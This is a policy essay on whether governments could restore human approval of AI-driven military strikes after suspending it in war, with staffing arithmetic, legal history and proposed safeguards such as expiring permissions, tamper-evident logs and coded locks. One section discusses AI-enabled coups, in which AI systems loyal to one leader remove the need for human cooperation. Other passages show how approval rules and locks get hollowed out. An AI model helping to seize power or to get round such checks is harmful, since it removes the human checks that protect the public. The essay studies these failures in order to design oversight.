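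A 1976 law let the two houses of Congress end a national emergency by a vote the president could not veto, but the Supreme Court ruled such votes unconstitutional in 1983. *Back to Good* (Weitzman 2021) points out that majorities in both houses can no longer take back emergency powers, because the president can veto their decision. President Trump did so in 2019, when Congress voted to end the emergency he had declared on the Mexican border. A Congress that wanted to restore an approval rule against a president's wishes would face the same obstacle.

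Vermeule (2008) accepts that the executive usually gains authority in an emergency, and asks whether it gains more than it would be given by a rational legislature, meaning one that revises its view of the risks as evidence comes in. After a war, such a legislature would restore human approval once the danger had fallen, unless the war had shown that the systems made fewer mistakes without it. If people had approved strikes carelessly and the software had caught errors they missed, the government might have good reason not to bring back the old rule unchanged.

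Posner and Vermeule demand a mechanism, and one is easier to find for approval rules than for government in general. The staff of an agency created in wartime have a reason to defend it afterwards. But when a government abolishes an approval rule during a war, it dismisses the people most likely to ask for the rule's return, while the commanders who gained freedom keep their posts. This makes restoration harder but not impossible. In 2021, for example, Biden restored the White House approval requirement that Trump had dropped for strikes outside war zones.

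### The pressure to keep up

In a war where two armies hunt each other's rocket launchers, a launcher might need four minutes to fire and drive away, while human approval of a strike takes six. An army that insisted on approval would hardly ever hit one, so it would drop the rule, and its enemy would soon do the same. After the war, neither would want to restore approval first, because the next war might begin with a rocket attack. Neither could rely on the other to slow down too, because an enemy cannot easily see an internal approval rule or reciprocate it.

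Pentagon planners used similar reasoning in their April 2026 targeting doctrine. According to NDTV, they expected AI to shorten the time between detecting a target and striking it, and to speed up operations. They added an appendix on past attempts to automate targeting, in which they caution that automation does not replace human thinking.

The pressure for speed weakens when the fighting stops. In peacetime there are no launchers to hit, and a government with an approval rule only has to pay some salaries and put up with its commanders' complaints. That makes peace a good time to write the rule down again, but it may last only until the next war. Navies accepted the submarine rules in peacetime, and the United States dropped them within hours of entering the Second World War. The need for speed is therefore a weak reason to doubt that governments could write the rule down again, but a stronger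 reason to doubt that they would follow it in war, at least for targets that can escape within minutes.

Many targets, such as bridges or an apartment block where an army believes a commander lives, cannot move, so taking six minutes to approve a strike on them rarely makes much difference. These are also the strikes in which a mistake is most likely to kill many civilians. A restored rule could exempt defensive fire against incoming missiles but require approval for every strike on a building where people live.

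AI also speeds up the steps before approval. Suppose it took an hour before the war to find, identify and assign a target, and software cuts that to ten minutes. With six minutes for approval, the total falls from 66 minutes to 16. The army is slower than one without approvals, but still about four times as fast as it was before the war.

The hard part is deciding which targets are urgent. A launcher parked inside an inhabited building is a fleeting target, but it also endangers the people upstairs. Commanders who want fewer approvals will have reason to call more targets fleeting, and an exemption written for missile defence could expand to cover most of the war. Commanders also loosen rules for reasons other than speed, as Israel's military leadership did in October 2023.

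### What an army would have to rebuild

For targets that will stay where they are, the main burden of approval is staffing. Suppose an army attacks 200 targets an hour, and three people must approve each attack. An analyst confirms what the target is, a specialist estimates how many civilians are near it, and an officer decides whether to attack. Each needs two minutes per target.

That makes 200 × 3 × 2 = 1,200 minutes of work every hour, so 20 approvers must be on duty at once. Filling one post day and night takes about five people, because a week has 168 hours and each person can cover about 34 of them after leave, illness and training. The army therefore needs about 100 approvers.

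This is a minimum, because 20 approvers who are busy every minute can't catch up once they fall behind. An average of 33 targets arrive every ten minutes. If 60 arrive in one ten-minute period, the approvers fall 160 minutes of work behind and stay behind as long as targets keep coming at the usual rate. With 25 approvers on duty and 125 on staff, they would clear the backlog from the same burst in about 22 minutes.

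Suppose the government suspends the rule, disbands the staff, and fights for two more years. After the war, a new defence minister wants to restore the approvals.

- People: most of the former approvers have moved to other units or left the army. Some work for the companies that make the targeting software.
- Training: if ten approvers remain and each can train five people in a six-month course, the army has 60 approvers after six months and can reach 100 within a year. If none remain, it must first write a course and find instructors.
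- Software gates: a gate is a point in a program where an attack stops until someone with the right credentials approves it. Engineers have removed the gates and written two years of updates without them. The new version may no longer save the images and estimates that an approver needs to see.
- Legal authority: someone must issue an order that restores the approvers' right to refuse a strike, and that says what happens to a commander who goes around them.

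The weapons may be the slowest part to change. In Ukraine, both armies jam radio signals so heavily that some drones steer themselves over the last few hundred metres, after a pilot has chosen the target. If an army bought drones that choose their own targets and have no radio link, it could not send them an approval in flight. It would have to refit them, retire them, or settle for approving each launch instead of each attack.

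The cost of staff alone should not be a serious obstacle to restoring the rule. If each approver costs $150,000 a year, 100 of them cost $15 million, or about as much as four Patriot interceptor missiles. If the new rule exempts engagements against incoming drones and missiles, and these make up 150 of the 200 engagements each hour, the army needs only five approvers on duty and a staff of 25. A government that called the rule too expensive to restore would probably have another reason for rejecting it.

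A government could also restore the rule in name only, with far fewer staff. If each approval took 20 seconds, the time Israeli officers reported spending on some of the names Lavender produced, four approvers on duty could handle all 200 engagements, which would require a total staff of 20. The government could then truthfully say that three people approve every strike. Outsiders would need figures on time spent and proposals refused to tell how cursory the approvals were.

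### A leader who does not want the rule back

So far the defence minister has wanted the approvals restored. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes a more troubling situation, in which a leader uses AI to seize power. Leaders who seize power illegally have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and those people have sometimes refused. In August 1991, Soviet special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within three days of its start. If AI systems loyal to one leader could do the work of soldiers and officials, that leader would no longer need human cooperation.

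Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar wrote about coups, not targeting rules, but their reasoning also applies to restoring approval rules. The 100 approvers in the example know what the army is attacking and can refuse to take part. A leader who has fought a war without them, and who might want to use the same forces against opponents at home, has a strong reason not to bring them back. Trump's June 2026 memorandum calls for military AI that respects the chain of command, which would help against a rebellious colonel but not against the person at the top of the chain.

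Courts could order a leader to restore the rule, but they usually act late. *Holmes on Emergencies*, a law article on Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, describes a cycle in which American judges first defer to the government's claims of emergency and reassert themselves later. In December 1944, as Vladeck (2025) recounts, the Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of Japanese Americans by six votes to three. The army had announced the day before that it was lifting the exclusion. The Court was bolder after the Civil War, ruling in the Milligan case of 1866 that the army could not try civilians where the ordinary courts were open. *Lost Theory of American Emergency Constitutionalism* treats that ruling as a sign of a wider backlash against Lincoln's wartime powers.

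Judges can also decide that an emergency has ended. In 1924 Holmes wrote for the Supreme Court that a wartime rent law for Washington could lose its force once the housing shortage that justified it ended. A court could apply the same reasoning to a law that suspended human approval "for the duration of hostilities". But people under attack abroad can seldom bring such a case. In 2010 a federal judge dismissed a suit by the father of Anwar al-Awlaki, an American preacher in Yemen, to stop the government from killing his son. An American drone killed al-Awlaki the following year. On this record, courts are more likely to protect citizens at home than to restore a procedure for choosing targets overseas.

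Legislatures control the money that automated forces need for ammunition, spare parts and computing. Ackerman notes that in the Roman Republic, a dictator appointed for an emergency still depended on the Senate for funds. The American Congress could refuse to pay for a system without approval gates, and vetoing the budget would not give the president money to spend. But legislatures are reluctant to cut off funds while troops are fighting, and a leader willing to disobey a court might also spend money without permission, though he would need officials and suppliers to cooperate.

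Soldiers are probably still the strongest check for now. The drones of 2026 need people to load, repair and guard them and to maintain their software. If enough of those people stopped work, most automated units would be useless within days or weeks. Armed forces are also still mostly human, and a leader with a few thousand loyal drones could not hold a large country against them. This check would weaken if machines took over maintenance and guard duty too. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore want safeguards in place beforehand, including AI systems that refuse to help with a coup.

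It would be risky to count on the American constitution to restore approval rules dropped in a war. Huq and Ginsburg (2018), law professors at the University of Chicago, think its safeguards against a gradual decline of democracy are weak and that the outcome depends more on the quality of political leaders and on popular resistance. Automated forces would make that resistance less effective if they fired on crowds that soldiers would have spared. This does not rule out restoration under a government that still has to win elections and needs its soldiers' cooperation, but a leader who needed neither could fairly easily ignore a written rule on approving strikes.

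### Measures to take before a war

A legislature can make any suspension of the approval rule expire unless legislators vote to extend it, so that restoring the rule doesn't require a vote. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, proposes something similar for American emergency powers in general, with declarations ending after about 20 days unless Congress approves them.

Under Ackerman's version, a state of emergency becomes harder to renew over time. The executive could act alone for a week or two, and a simple majority could then extend the emergency for two or three months. Renewal would then require 60 per cent of the vote, 70 per cent two months later, and 80 per cent after that. By about the eighth month, 21 members of a chamber of 100 could end the emergency by voting against renewal. Ackerman expected this to make leaders more careful from the start, because they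 would soon need their opponents' votes.

An exception with an expiry date might lapse in the middle of a battle, and an enemy could plan around the date. Whether expiry ends the exception also depends on the rules for renewal. Ackerman noted in 2004 that Israel had been under a state of emergency since its founding, because a simple majority could keep renewing declarations that each lasted at most a year. The Romans did better with a six-month term that nobody could renew. By Ackerman's count, about ninety dictators held the office over three centuries and none overstayed. But he designed his own system for occasional terrorist attacks and did not expect any legal structure to survive very frequent ones. In a long war, with missiles landing on its cities, a parliament might repeatedly reach an 80 per cent majority for renewal.

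Logs kept by another body would show what the systems did while nobody was approving their attacks. For each engagement, the log could record what the system proposed, what evidence it used, how many civilian deaths it predicted, and whether anyone intervened. After the war, a legislature could compare this record with the period before the suspension and judge whether the approvers had prevented mistakes. The Senate's draft defence bill would require such records, but the Pentagon would keep them itself.

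An army could keep its logs secret during a war and still let an outside auditor check them afterwards. Each entry can contain a short code calculated from the previous entry, so changing or deleting an entry later breaks the sequence. During the war, the army would send the auditor only these codes, which the auditor would later check against the full records. Reading the logs takes more resources than storing them. At 200 engagements an hour, the army makes 4,800 a day, and checking 1 per cent of them for half an hour each takes 24 hours of work daily.

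The codes would reveal a deleted entry but not an attack that the system never recorded. Auditors also need someone willing to act on what they find. Ackerman wanted opposition parties to hold a majority on the committees that oversee an emergency, since the government's own supporters have less reason to publish its errors. A government could still classify the findings, and an enemy who stole the full logs would learn how the army chooses its targets.

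The army could also keep some of its approvers. In the example, keeping 20 of the 100 would cost about $3 million a year. During the suspension, they could review a sample of completed strikes, train replacements, and insist that new software still store the information an approver needs. If each later trained four people in a six-month course, the army would have all 100 approvers again when the course ended.

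Keeping qualified approvers on staff is probably the best value of the four measures, but it is also easy to undo, as happened with the Pentagon's civilian-harm centre in 2025. A law could set a minimum number of approvers and require the army to publish how many it has, which would at least make cuts visible. Even then, approvers who have spent several years only reviewing old strikes may be too slow or too deferential when they again have to refuse a commander during a battle.

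Technical locks would do more to stop a commander from dropping the rule on his own. Targeting software could be built to start an attack only with a valid approval code, and another organisation could hold the key that turns this requirement off. Coded locks on nuclear weapons work roughly this way. To suspend the rule in an emergency, the key holder would issue a permission that expires after, say, 72 hours. If nobody renewed it, the software would require approval codes again without any further order.

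Nuclear weapons sit unused for decades, whereas the army in the example attacks 200 targets an hour. A lost radio link or a stolen key could leave the army unable to fire, so it would need backup key holders and secure links, all tested constantly. Commanders would ask for permissions that last months, as a precaution, and the key holder might agree. Locks have been made ineffective before, as when the code on the Minuteman crews' panel was eight zeros. Engineers can also remove a software lock in an update, which is much easier than altering thousands of warheads, so the outside organisation would have to approve updates too. If the president can dismiss the key holder, the lock will restrain generals and colonels but not the president.
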